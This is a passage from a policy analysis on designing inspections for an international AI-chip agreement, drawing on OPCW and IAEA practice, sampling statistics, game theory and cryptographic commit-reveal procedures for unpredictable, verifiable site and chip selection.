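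Geography determines half of a plant's chance. The other half depends on "technical points", which follow the same formula but replace the number of plants with the sum of their relevance scores. Within a state, a plant's share of these points is proportional to its score. For each draw:

plant's chance = ½ × (state's share of all geographical points ÷ number of plants in the state) + ½ × (state's share of all technical points × plant's score ÷ sum of scores in the state)

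An inspectorate that covers AI facilities in many countries could use a similar formula. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. If the number of visits were proportional to the square root of computing power, the United States would get fewer than three visits for each one in China.

### The score and the pools

The OPCW revised the method in 2012 to send more inspections to the most relevant plants. The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes the new relevance score, called A15:

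A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make the relevant organic chemicals | Their number |
| M | Yearly production | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, 1 for less or more |
| G | Type of product | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 7 if a plant on the site makes them, otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if more than ten years or never, otherwise years ÷ 10 |

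Scores vary widely because the factors are multiplied. A site with four plants, medium production, the highest product category and a phosphorus plant would score 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 1,176 if inspectors had never visited. A single plant that makes 20,000 tonnes of a chemical in the lowest category would score 1.

The OPCW chose the new values for product types to match inspectors' assessments of how relevant the plants they visited were. Those assessments concern what a plant could do, not whether its owner is likely to break the treaty. The OPCW could hardly have tested the score against violations, because its 521 inspections of ordinary plants up to the end of 2007 found none.

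Each year, the OPCW takes the plants it has never inspected, ranks them by score within each state and divides each state's list into thirds. The top third from every state goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the bottom third into pool C. Plants that have already been inspected go into pool D. The Director-General reserves a share of inspections for pool D, and 85% of the rest go to pool A, 10% to B and 5% to C. The OPCW describes this split as a balance between targeting and deterrence.

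*Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) reports that 4,278 plants were open to inspection in 2015, with a budget for 169 inspections. The OPCW reserved 34 of the inspections for repeat visits. The 85-10-5 rule assigns about 115 of the other 135 to pool A, 13 or 14 to pool B and seven to pool C.

Ranking plants within each state means that a state with only low-scoring plants still puts a third of them in pool A. The rounding rules, read literally, also put a state's only uninspected plant in pool B, even if it has one of the highest scores in the world.

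If a draw selects more plants in a state than the treaty allows, the OPCW moves the extra inspections to other states, following the order of the draw. This mostly affects the few states with hundreds of plants. A state with 1,000 plants can get at most 20 inspections, or 2% of its plants, while a state with 20 plants can get four, or 20%.

### How well the OPCW reaches the riskiest plants

The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) covers the plan for 2022 and seems to be the latest detailed assessment. Sites that scored at least 100, which the OPCW calls high-relevance, made up 22% of the sites open to inspection and 40% of the planned inspections, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as other sites.

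In 2019, high-relevance sites made up 16% of sites and 31% of inspections, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020). That also makes them about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as other sites. Their share of inspections rose, but apparently because there were more of them, not because the targeting had improved. The 2020 assessment concluded that the method only "partially achieves" its goals, but the 2023 assessment found that it achieves them.

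Both assessments found that the score makes little difference to which plants the OPCW selects within a pool. In the 2022 plan, sites scoring below 10 made up 14% of pool A but 25% of the inspections planned there. Sites scoring 100 or more made up 37% of the pool and 42% of the inspections, only slightly more than expected by chance.

The geographical points probably explain much of this. Suppose a pool contains plants from just two states. One has four plants that each score 10, and the other has 100 plants that each score 200. Under the formula, each low-scoring plant is about 4.5 times as likely to be selected as each high-scoring one. The square root has the same effect on the technical points, because it limits how much a state's total rises with the scores of its plants.

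In return, the OPCW reaches more countries. Its member states want at least 50%, and if possible 60%, of the states with inspectable facilities to be inspected each year. The figure was 52% in 2019, and the plans for 2021 and 2022 would have reached 56% and 53%. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2022) bases its assessment on the plan for 2021 because the pandemic limited inspectors to 38 of the 162 ordinary plants budgeted for that year.

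The member states have not settled the method. The OPCW still called it an interim measure in 2023, and its 2024 consultations with them covered site selection, among other subjects.

### Sengupta and Hassan's test

Sengupta and Hassan asked whether the OPCW's formula was the best way to divide inspections among states. They looked for the formula that would maximize the expected number of states in which inspectors detect at least one violation. They didn't count further violations in the same state, because one discovery may already lead to more intensive inspections there.

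They tested several formulas on the plants that 77 states had declared by the end of 2006. These included the OPCW's current one and a family in which a state's chance is proportional to its number of plants raised to a power. The best power was generally about 0.5, which is the square root. With 100 inspections, each with a 1% chance of detecting a violation, the formulas gave these results:

| Formula | Expected number of states with a detected violation |
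|---|---|
| Lowest result among the formulas tested | 0.949 |
| OPCW formula since 2008 | 0.978 |
| Best power | 0.979 |
| Best possible formula of any shape | 0.982 |

The OPCW's formula comes within 0.4% of the best possible result, but even the worst formula in the comparison comes within 4%. When each inspection has only a 1% chance of detecting something, two inspections in the same state rarely both do, so it hardly matters how the inspectorate divides them. With 100 inspections, almost any reasonable formula gives a total close to one. The test shows that using the square root does no harm, but it is weak evidence for choosing the square root over other formulas.

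The best possible formula gives all states with more than 340 plants the same chance of selection. The treaty's limit reaches 20 inspections at 340 plants, so selecting these states more often would be pointless.

Sengupta and Hassan tested only the geographical half of the OPCW's formula. They assumed that an inspection has the same chance of detecting a violation at every plant in every state, "for mathematical simplicity as well as political correctness", and that the result of one inspection does not affect the chances of another. If every plant is equally likely to be in violation, there is no reason to target any of them, so the test cannot show whether a risk score would help. The states in the test also don't move their violations in response to the formula.

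### A risk score for AI facilities

An inspectorate for AI chips could build a score from information it would already have, as the OPCW does. Four factors seem useful, though each has a weakness.

| Factor | What would raise the score | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator history | Unaccounted chips or late declarations at the operator's sites | A new operator has no history |
| Discrepancies | Power use, purchases or transfers that do not fit the declared chips | Most may be clerical errors |
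| Newest chips | More computing power in each chip a state could take | Counted twice if the measure of size is already performance |
| Ease of removal | Chips in separate servers, in a shared hall or close to a border | Operators can rearrange equipment |

Discrepancies between declarations can be too common to treat each one as suspicious. The OPCW reports that states declared 807 large transfers of controlled chemicals between countries for 2023, and that the sender's and receiver's declarations did not match in 567 of them (70%). If transfers of AI chips produced as many mismatches, a score that counted every one would raise the weight of most facilities. It would be better to count only discrepancies that an operator has failed to explain within a set time.

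The inspectorate could then combine the risk weight with size:

selection chance = visits per year × (chips × risk weight) / sum of (chips × risk weight) over all facilities

Suppose ten of the invented state's 40 medium sites have a risk weight of 3 and every other facility has a weight of 1. With ten visits a year, the chance of selection rises from 4% to 11% for each higher-risk site. It falls from 4% to 3.7% for each of the other medium sites, from 20% to 18.5% for each large site, and from 100% to 93% for each very large site, so the very large sites are no longer certain to be selected.

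Weights need an upper limit, particularly if the inspectorate multiplies several factors. Four factors of 3 would give a weight of 81, so a site with 1,000 chips would count as much as one with 81,000 chips and a weight of 1. Limiting the combined weight to 3 or 4 would prevent a site from receiving most of the visits because of a single bad year.

The OPCW's staff developed its score, and the Director-General reviews the shares for the pools each year. This seems a reasonable model for an AI agreement. The states could agree on the list of factors and the maximum weight, while the inspectorate chose the values and calculated the scores. Letting states nominate facilities in other countries would add information from their intelligence services, but a state could also use nominations to send inspectors to a competitor's data centers. If an agreement allowed nominations, each one could raise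 a facility's weight by a small fixed amount.

### Targeting against randomness

Suppose a score divides the 100 facilities into 20 high-risk sites and 80 others, and that facilities within each group are equally likely to be visited. The state has removed chips from one site, and inspectors will notice if they go there. The inspectorate could make all ten visits to high-risk sites, make seven there and three to the others, or ignore the score.

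| Plan | Chance for each high-risk site | Chance for each other site | Detection if the violation is equally likely to be in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten visits to high-risk sites | 0.5 | 0 | 25% |
| Seven high-risk, three others | 0.35 | 0.0375 | 19% |
| Random draw from all 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

If q is the probability that the violation is at a high-risk site, pure targeting detects it with probability 0.5 × q, while a random draw detects it with probability 0.1 regardless of q. Targeting is therefore better on average if q is above 0.2. Since the high-risk group contains 20% of facilities, the risk score only has to do better than chance to meet this condition.

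The 7-3 split gives an average of 0.0375 + 0.3125 × q, which is lower than pure targeting when q is above 0.2 and lower than a random draw when q is below 0.2. An inspectorate that knew q, and knew it would not change, would have no reason to divide its visits this way.

But q may change once the state learns the plan. If all ten visits go to high-risk sites, the state can take chips from one of the other 80 with no risk of detection. In the worst case, the detection probability is zero with pure targeting, 3.75% with the 7-3 split and 10% with a random draw.

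Targeting works well against an operator that secretly sells chips from its own data center, because the operator can't easily move the scheme to another company's site and q is therefore fairly stable. But a government that controls all 100 facilities can choose the site least likely to be visited.

### When the state knows the score

Game theory studies decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Sengupta and Hassan cite *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 book by Avenhaus and Canty, as an example of using game theory to plan inspections that someone is trying to evade. In the simplest, static version of such a game, the inspectorate chooses which sites to visit and the state chooses where to cheat. Each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice.

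The inspectorate must choose sites at random, so that the state can know no more than each site's chance of a visit. Those chances should be equal if a violation is worth the same to the state at every site and inspectors can detect it equally well. Otherwise, the site with the lowest chance of a visit would be the best place to cheat.

Unequal chances make sense when some sites are more attractive to the state. Suppose removing chips from a high-risk site would give the state 3,000 H100-equivalents, while another site would give it 1,000. If inspectors visit the site, the state gains nothing and pays a penalty that it values at 5,000 H100-equivalents. If p is the chance of a visit, then:

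expected gain = (1 − p) × value of the chips − p × penalty

The state will choose the site with the highest expected gain, and the inspectorate wants that highest gain to be as low as possible.

| Plan | State's expected gain at a high-risk site | State's expected gain at another site | The better of the two for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten visits to high-risk sites | −1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
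| Seven high-risk, three others | 200 | 775 | 775 |
| Six high-risk, four others | 600 | 700 | 700 |
| Random draw from all 100 | 2,200 | 400 | 2,200 |

Ignoring the score is the worst of these plans, because it leaves the most valuable sites with too little protection. Pure targeting fully protects the high-risk sites but gives the state a reason to cheat at the others. The 6-4 split does best, though the inspectorate could improve on it slightly by averaging 5.8 visits a year to high-risk sites. The state would then expect to gain the same 684 H100-equivalents wherever it cheated.

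The 6-4 split gives each high-risk site a 30% chance of a visit and each other site a 5% chance. Any site could be visited, and the state cannot gain by learning the chances. The OPCW's pools work similarly, with 5% of first-time inspections going to the plants with the lowest scores.

The state would still expect to gain from cheating under every plan in the table, and a better score alone can't change that. To bring the state's expected gain to zero at all 100 sites, the inspectorate would need to make 21 visits a year, or the penalty would have to be worth a little over 12,000 H100-equivalents instead of 5,000.

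These numbers depend on how much the state values a violation, which the inspectorate can only guess. The example also shows that new chips and easy removal belong in a score, because they make a site more attractive to a state choosing where to cheat. An operator's bad record matters if it suggests that the operator would help it cheat, but the state could respond by using an operator with a clean record.

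A state may also be able to lower a site's score without making it any safer. Under the OPCW's formula, a plant that declares 10,000 tonnes of production scores a third as much as one that declares 9,900. An AI operator could similarly exploit any sharp threshold, such as a higher weight for sites where more than half the chips are new. Weights that rise gradually would reduce the benefit of a small change. The inspectorate should also rely mainly on information it can check.

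### When a score looks like an accusation

A high risk score can look like an accusation, even if it only means that a building has many new chips and several exits. Governments may object if their facilities score higher than a rival's, and operators may fear losing customers. States can be sensitive about such labels. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons still has the OPCW refer to it as "a State Party" in public documents instead of naming it.

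The OPCW responds by publishing its formula and applying it to every state. A plant's score depends on what it makes, how much it makes and when inspectors last came, not on its country. A government can calculate the scores of its own plants and challenge mistakes in the data. Dividing each state's plants into thirds also helps, because any state with two or more uninspected plants will normally have at least one in pool A, so being in that pool does not single a country out. The division also weakens targeting, since a low-scoring plant can be in pool A simply because the others in its country score even lower.

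An AI inspectorate could publish the factors and their weights but share each facility's score only with the state concerned. Operator history would be the most sensitive factor, because it records past problems. Those problems could stop counting after a few years without new ones, and operators could have a right to correct errors. Intelligence reports fit badly into a score with published factors, since the inspectorate might be unable to explain them to the state. The inspectorate could better use them in a separate quota for urgent inspections.

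Publishing the rules lets the state work out which sites are least likely to be selected. In the example with ten visits, that would make pure targeting ineffective. The 6-4 split is already based on the assumption that the state knows these chances, so it would limit the state's expected gain to 700 H100-equivalents even if the inspectorate published every score.

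## More facilities or more chips per facility

With time for 1,000 checks a year, the inspectorate could check 100 chips in each of ten facilities or 20 in each of 50. The better choice depends on how similar the chips within a facility are and how much a visit costs compared with a check.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the invented state has its million chips at 100 sites, with 10,000 at each, and inspectors are equally likely to visit any site.

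### Why checks in one building are worth less

If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors spread 1,000 checks over the whole state, they will find about ten missing chips and correctly estimate a shortfall of about 1%. Visiting ten sites and checking 100 chips at each works just as well if every site has lost 1% of its chips. But if one site is empty and the other 99 are complete, inspectors will miss the empty site nine times out of ten and estimate that nothing is missing. The tenth time, they will find 100 missing chips and estimate a shortfall of 10%. The last 99 checks at the empty site add almost nothing to what inspectors learned from the first.

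The within-facility correlation, r, measures how alike chips in the same facility are in this respect. Suppose a share d of all chips is missing, and inspectors have just found one missing chip. The chance that another chip from the same facility is also missing is:

chance = d + r × (1 − d)

The second chip is no more likely to be missing than any other chip in the state if r is 0, and is certain to be missing if r is 1. If 1% of chips are missing and r is 0.05, the second chip has about a 6% chance of being missing.

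The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the variance (the average squared error) of the estimated shortfall. With m checks at each site:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the total number of checks by the design effect gives the number of scattered checks that would be equally accurate.

| r | Design effect with 100 checks per site | Scattered checks as accurate as 1,000 checks at ten sites |
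|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 503 |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

### The best number of checks for a fixed budget

Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, use a simple cost formula for household surveys that also fits inspections. If a visit costs c1, each check costs c2, and inspectors make n visits with m checks on each:

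total cost = n × (c1 + c2 × m)

For a given budget, the variance of the estimate is proportional to (c1 + c2 × m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r) / m. Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on m. One is c1 × (1 − r) / m, which falls as inspectors check more chips per visit, because they make fewer trips for the same number of checks. The other is c2 × r × m, which rises, because they check more chips that resemble each other. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal:

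m = √[(c1 / c2) × (1 − r) / r]

The budget does not appear in this formula, so an inspectorate with more money should make more visits, not longer ones.

Suppose a visit takes 50 inspector-days, including travel, preparation and reporting, and each check takes another 0.02 inspector-days, so one inspector can check 50 chips a day. The best number of checks per visit is then about 497 if r is 0.01, 218 if r is 0.05 and 50 if r is 0.5.

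These numbers are much higher than in household surveys. Aliaga and Ren found an average r of 0.06 across 48 surveys. Reaching a new area typically cost 20 to 25 times as much as one more interview, so the best number of women to interview was 18 to 20 per area. In the inspection example, a visit costs 2,500 times as much as a check, so with the same r the best number would be 198 checks per facility.

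Missing the optimum often does little harm. The table shows how far the variance exceeds the lowest possible for the same budget.

| Checks per visit | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 317% | 66% | 2% |
| 100 | 44% | 5% | 1% |
| 218 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 497 | 0% | 5% | 15% |

An inspectorate that does not know r could therefore check about 200 chips per visit and keep the variance within about 10% of its minimum in all three cases.

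### What visits cost in practice

The IAEA's records suggest that 50 inspector-days per visit is high but plausible. In 2021, its staff made 3,042 verifications in the field and spent 14,649 days there, an average of 4.8 days per verification. Its figures for 2023 give an average of 4.6 days.

Field days leave out preparation, reporting and analysis. The IAEA's 280 inspectors were part of a safeguards staff of 873 in 2021. If each person worked 220 days a year, the cost of a verification depends on whose time counts:

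| Time included | Days per verification | Best number of checks if r is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' days in the field | 4.8 | 68 |
| All of the inspectors' working time | 20 | 138 |
| All safeguards staff | 63 | 245 |

The last row overstates the cost of a visit because it includes staff who work on cameras, satellite images and laboratory samples. All three rows also include time spent checking nuclear material, which the formula counts separately. Even so, the best number of checks varies by less than a factor of four across the rows, although the highest cost is 13 times the lowest.

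The IAEA's regular safeguards budget for 2023 was €162 million, or about €52,000 for each of its 3,136 verifications. The number of verifications has changed little since then. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 for 2025.

Inspectors' pay accounts for part of this cost. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put annual pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000, so 50 inspector-days would cost about $18,000 to $30,000. They warn that senior machine-learning engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Reading serial numbers does not require such engineers, though other parts of an AI agreement might. Higher pay would reduce the number of visits an inspectorate could afford, but if it raised the costs of visits and checks by the same proportion, the best number of checks per visit would not change.

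The time needed to check a chip is less certain than the time needed to visit a facility. Shavit assumes that an inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, or about 0.22 inspector-days per chip, which is 11 times the figure used here. At that rate, with 50 inspector-days per visit and an r of 0.05, the best number of chips to check per facility falls from 218 to about 66.

A time limit may also prevent inspectors from checking the best number of chips at each facility. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2021), an OPCW inspection lasts 24 hours at an ordinary chemical plant and 96 hours at a plant with more tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals. If each inspector checks 50 chips per working day, four inspectors could check 200 in a day, but checking 497 in a day would take ten.

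### Checking chips without a visit

US export control officials face the same costs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* judges that the $450 million requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security for 2027 would still leave the bureau short of resources. One of the paper's alternatives is to ask owners to send specific chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours.

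Return requests would nearly eliminate the cost of reaching a new facility, so the inspectorate could spread its sample across the whole state. A thousand requests a year would affect 0.1% of the invented state's chips. For comparison, operators of a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year because they failed.

But a returned chip only shows that the owner could retrieve it in time. A state that had moved the chip to a secret hall an hour away could still send it to the embassy before the deadline. This may matter little for export controls, where the main question is whether a chip has left the country. An AI agreement that requires chips to stay in declared buildings would still need site visits.

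### A correlation the state can influence

Survey organizations estimate r from earlier surveys. An AI inspectorate would have none, and r is unknown for chip diversion. If inspectors found every chip in place in the first few years, they still couldn't estimate r, because it depends on how missing chips cluster. They might learn how paperwork errors cluster, but a state might not divert chips in the same pattern.

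The state can also influence r by choosing where to take chips. Suppose it wants 10,000:

| Where the state takes 10,000 chips | r | Detection with ten visits of 100 checks | Detection with fifty visits of 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from each of the 100 sites | 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 from each of ten sites | 0.09 | 67% | over 99% |
| All 10,000 from one site | 1 | 10% | 50% |

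The state does best by emptying one building, which also involves the fewest operators. If an inspectorate assumed a low r because honest errors are scattered, it would make a few long visits and leave most buildings unvisited, which would make emptying one building even safer for the state.

### Wide and deep designs compared

The textbook formula minimizes the error in the estimated number of missing chips. If the inspectorate wants to find at least one missing chip, it can compare the chances of detection directly.

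Suppose one site is missing 200 chips, or 2% of its total, and no other site is missing any. Ten visits have a 10% chance of including that site, and 100 checks there have an 87% chance of finding a missing chip, so the overall detection probability is 0.087. Fifty visits have a 50% chance of including the site, and 20 checks there have a 33% chance of finding a missing chip, so the overall probability is 0.166, nearly twice as high.

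| Chips missing | Ten visits, 100 checks each | Ten visits, 300 checks each | Fifty visits, 20 checks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of one site | 3.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| 2% of one site | 8.7% | 10.0% | 16.6% |
| 20% of one site | 10% | 10% | 49% |
| 1% of every site | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Cost in inspector-days | 520 | 560 | 2,520 |

The wide design is better for the same number of checks, but it takes almost five times as many inspector-days, and stopping after 20 chips wastes most of each trip. With 2,520 inspector-days, an inspectorate could instead make 48 visits of 100 checks each, which would detect the 2% loss with a probability of 42%.

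The survey literature describes the same tradeoff. *Optimal sample sizes for group testing in two-stage sampling* notes that sampling many individuals in a few clusters is cheaper, but cites simulation studies in which more clusters mattered more than more individuals per cluster.

With a budget of 520 inspector-days and a 2% loss at one site, the best number of checks is about 200 per visit. The inspectorate could then make an average of 9.6 visits a year instead of ten, and the detection probability would rise from 8.7% to 9.5%. The best number is about 340 for a 1% loss and 95 for a 5% loss.

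### When a quota fixes the number of visits

If an agreement allows only ten visits, the inspectorate can't add visits by doing fewer checks, however large its budget. Increasing the checks per visit from 100 to 300 raises the probability of detecting a 2% loss at a visited site from 0.87 to 0.998. The overall probability rises only from 0.087 to 0.10, because inspectors still don't visit the site in nine years out of ten. Checking all 10,000 chips on every visit would not noticeably increase it further.

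The extra checks are still worth making if the inspected state accepts longer visits. They add only 40 inspector-days a year to the original 520, and they double the chance of detecting a 0.5% loss. But only more visits would help against a state that takes many chips from one building.

Actual coverage can be lower than 10%. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists five OPCW inspections in the United Kingdom in 2025, three of them at ordinary chemical plants. Sixty-six organizations had declared such production. If each had one plant and all the plants were equally likely to be chosen, each plant had a 4.5% chance of being inspected. One of the three inspections included chemical sampling and analysis, which makes an inspection more thorough but cannot raise a plant's chance of being inspected.

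### A rule of thumb

The inspectorate can first decide the smallest share of a site's chips whose loss would be serious. Four divided by that share is a reasonable number of chips to check per visit, and the rest of the budget can go to more visits. For a 2% loss, this means 200 checks, which would find a missing chip on 98% of visits to the affected site. If a quota has already fixed the number of visits, the inspectorate can check extra chips whenever it has time.

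The rule gives too many checks when visits take little inspector time. If a visit took five inspector-days instead of 50, the best number of checks for a 2% loss would be about 100. The rule also gives too many if the state is likely to empty whole buildings, since a few checks would reveal that.

Variation in facility size is a bigger problem. *Effects of Cluster Sizes on Variance Components in Two-Stage Sampling* (Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, 2015) reports that it greatly affects how much of the error comes from each stage. The textbook formula assumes equal sites, but the invented state's original facilities range from 1,000 chips to 100,000. A loss of 200 chips is 20% of a 1,000-chip site, where 14 checks would detect it with 95% probability. At a 100,000-chip site it is 0.2%, and the same probability would take about 1,500 checks, or three days' work for ten inspectors. If the number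 of missing chips matters more than their share, inspectors should check more chips at larger sites, even though chips would then lose the equal chance of selection that comes from checking 100 at every site.

The rule also assumes that every visit takes the same amount of inspector time. When the IAEA plans inspections, it considers how close facilities are to each other and tries to cover several objectives in one inspection, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). If each trip covered two nearby sites, and adding the second took ten inspector-days instead of 50, a budget of 520 inspector-days would cover about 16 sites with 100 checks each, instead of ten. The chance of detecting a 2% loss at one site would rise from 8.7% to about 14%, provided the agreement allowed 16 visits and the second site on each trip did not use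 the warning from the first visit to replace its missing chips.

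## Drawing a selection that neither side can predict or rig

The inspected state should be unable to predict the selection, the inspectorate should be unable to influence it, and both should be able to check it afterwards. If the state learns the selection early, it can fill the gaps at the selected sites before inspectors arrive, and the detection probabilities calculated so far no longer apply. An inspectorate that can steer the draw can send inspectors to the state's most sensitive sites every year while claiming that the sites were chosen at random.

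If the inspectorate draws the sample in private, the state has to trust that the draw was fair, but if the two sides draw it together in public, the state knows where the inspectors are going. Cryptography can avoid both problems by letting the inspectorate fix its part of the draw in advance, keep it secret, and later prove that it did not change it.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. One widely used function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one serial number in a list of a million gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. If the state sends the hash of a list today and the list itself next month, the inspectorate can hash the list and compare the two strings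 to see whether the list has changed.

A commitment fixes a secret in the same way. *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a safe. One side locks its data in the safe and gives the safe to the other side, which can't look inside without the key. The first side can no longer change the contents. With a hash function, the first side hands over the safe by publishing the hash of its secret, and opens it by revealing the secret.

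The secret has to be hard to guess. A typical laptop can compute about a million SHA-256 hashes a second (Rivest, 2018, *Consistent Sampling with Replacement*). If the inspectorate committed to a six-digit number, the state could hash all million possibilities in about a second and find the match. To prevent this, the inspectorate can attach a long random string to the number before hashing it, and reveal both later.

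States may also distrust each other's hash functions. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) combine functions from the US and Russian standards so that the system stays secure even if one function is weak.

### The draw step by step

Li and colleagues describe a similar draw for checking companies' emissions reports. The country and an international verifier each choose a random number, exchange commitments to those numbers and then reveal them. The sum of the two numbers determines which company the verifier checks. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

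In that design, the country learns the selection before the verifier arrives. This does little harm with emissions, because the companies' meters digitally sign every reading and the companies cannot alter the readings later. But a state with advance warning can bring missing chips back by truck. For AI chips, the inspectorate should therefore keep its number secret until the visits are over:

1. The state freezes its facility list at an agreed time and sends the inspectorate the list and its hash.
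2. The inspectorate sets each facility's selection chance, based on size and risk, and picks a secret random number. It sends the state a commitment to both.
3. The state picks its own random number and sends it openly.
4. The inspectorate combines the two numbers into the seed, from which a published procedure computes the selection.
5. The inspectorate keeps the selection secret until it gives notice of each visit.
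6. After the last visit, the inspectorate reveals its number and the selection chances. The state checks both against the commitment and repeats the calculation.

The state can't predict the selection because it doesn't know the inspectorate's number, and the inspectorate can't rig it because it fixed that number before seeing the state's. The inspectorate also has to fix the selection chances when it fixes its number. Otherwise, it could adjust a few risk weights after step 4 until the draw picked the site it wanted.

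If one seed determines a whole year's visits, the state may have to wait a year to check the draw. In the meantime, the inspectorate can offer partial proof by sending ten more commitments right after the draw, one for each destination, and opening each one when it gives notice of that visit. The state then knows that the inspectorate did not change the destination after the draw.

### A worked draw of ten facilities

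Suppose the invented state numbers its million chips from 0 to 999,999 in the order of its facility list, with the largest sites first. The inspectorate's secret number is 618,204 and the state's is 745,930, so the sum is 1,364,134.

With ten visits, the systematic draw by size selects points 100,000 chips apart. The first point is 64,134, the last five digits of the sum.

| Point on the list | Facility selected | Chips in that facility |
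|---|---|---|
| 64,134 to 464,134 (five points) | All five very large sites | 0 to 499,999 |
| 564,134 | 4th large site | 560,000 to 579,999 |
| 664,134 | 9th large site | 660,000 to 679,999 |
| 764,134 | 14th large site | 760,000 to 779,999 |
| 864,134 | 17th medium site | 864,000 to 867,999 |
| 964,134 | 5th small site | 964,000 to 964,999 |

When the inspectorate reveals 618,204, a state official can check the whole draw with a pencil.

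The example also shows why the state must freeze the list first. If the state knew the seed and could still edit the list, it could move 200 chips on paper from the last medium site to the first large one. The 17th medium site would then start at chip 864,200, so the ninth visit would go to the 16th instead, and the other visits would stay the same.

A real draw needs longer random numbers. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, describes how an internet standards body picks ten committee members from about 100 volunteers. The draw needs 44 bits of randomness, or about 14 decimal digits, so that any group of ten can be chosen.

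The inspectorate can also use the seed to shuffle the sites within each size group. In the method Rivest describes, a computer hashes the seed together with each item's name to give the item a "ticket number", then sorts the items by ticket number, from lowest to highest. The same method can set the order of the visits.

### Drawing serial numbers on arrival

Inside the building, the two sides repeat the procedure with chips instead of facilities. When inspectors reach the 17th medium site, the operator hands over the current list of the site's 4,000 chips, and the inspectors check that it matches what the state has declared. The two sides draw 100 serial numbers only after this check.

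This draw needs no long period of secrecy, because checking starts at once. The lead inspector could seal a number in an envelope and the host could announce another. They would then open the envelope and combine the two numbers into a seed.

Suppose five chips have serial numbers ending in 01 to 05, and the seed gives them ticket numbers of 0.62, 0.08, 0.91, 0.35 and 0.17. A sample of two takes the lowest tickets, which belong to 02 and 05. If inspectors have time for a third chip, they take 04. If 02 turns out to be a typing error, 05 still comes before 04. Under a method based on positions in the list, deleting one entry could change every later selection.

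Drawing the selection on arrival makes it much harder for an operator to hide missing chips. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 chips at a very large site are missing. Checking 100 chips at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one missing chip, but on average only one of the 100 is missing. An operator that knew the selection a day early would usually have to bring back at most two chips to be sure of passing, instead of all 1,000.

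If the operator knew the seed before freezing the list, it might not have to bring back any missing chips. When the seed selects positions in the list, the operator could fill those positions with chips that are present. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) warns of the same trick in election audits and suggests choosing the seed after officials have stacked the ballots in their final order. Ticket numbers based on serial numbers make the order irrelevant, but the operator could still omit missing chips with low ticket numbers from the list.

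The state can commit to its chip lists without handing them all over. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) propose a way for North Korea to declare its nuclear sites and reveal them one at a time. The state makes a commitment for each site, hashes the commitments in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. It publishes only that hash. The invented state could reveal one of its 100 chip lists by providing the list and about seven hashes that connect it to the published one. The other 99 lists would stay secret.

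Chips move legitimately during the year, so the state has to update these commitments. Perry and Zhukov's warhead system links each new entry to the previous ones, which prevents a state from changing earlier entries unnoticed. Making the commitments takes little computing time. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) reports tests in which committing to 100,000 items took a fifth of a second.

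### Public beacons

A randomness beacon publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a design that issues a signed and time-stamped 512-bit number about once a minute. Each number combines the outputs of at least two random number generators. One aim is to stop auditors from biasing their selections and to stop the people they audit from knowing the selections in advance.

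A rival state might not trust a beacon run by a US agency. It may find drand easier to accept, because several organizations run it jointly. At its launch, the group behind drand, the League of Entropy, included Cloudflare, Protocol Labs and universities in Switzerland and Chile, according to Verdict. The drand network that Karamuk and colleagues use publishes a number every three seconds, and nobody can predict it unless enough of the operators collude.

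If the seed comes only from a beacon, however, the state learns the selection at the same moment as the inspectorate, because both have the facility list and the procedure and can run the draw as soon as the number appears. In the worked example, the state would know in January that no inspector was coming to 90 of its sites, which hold 435,000 chips. Keeping the risk weights secret would make the state less certain of the selection, but it could still make a good guess from the facilities' sizes.

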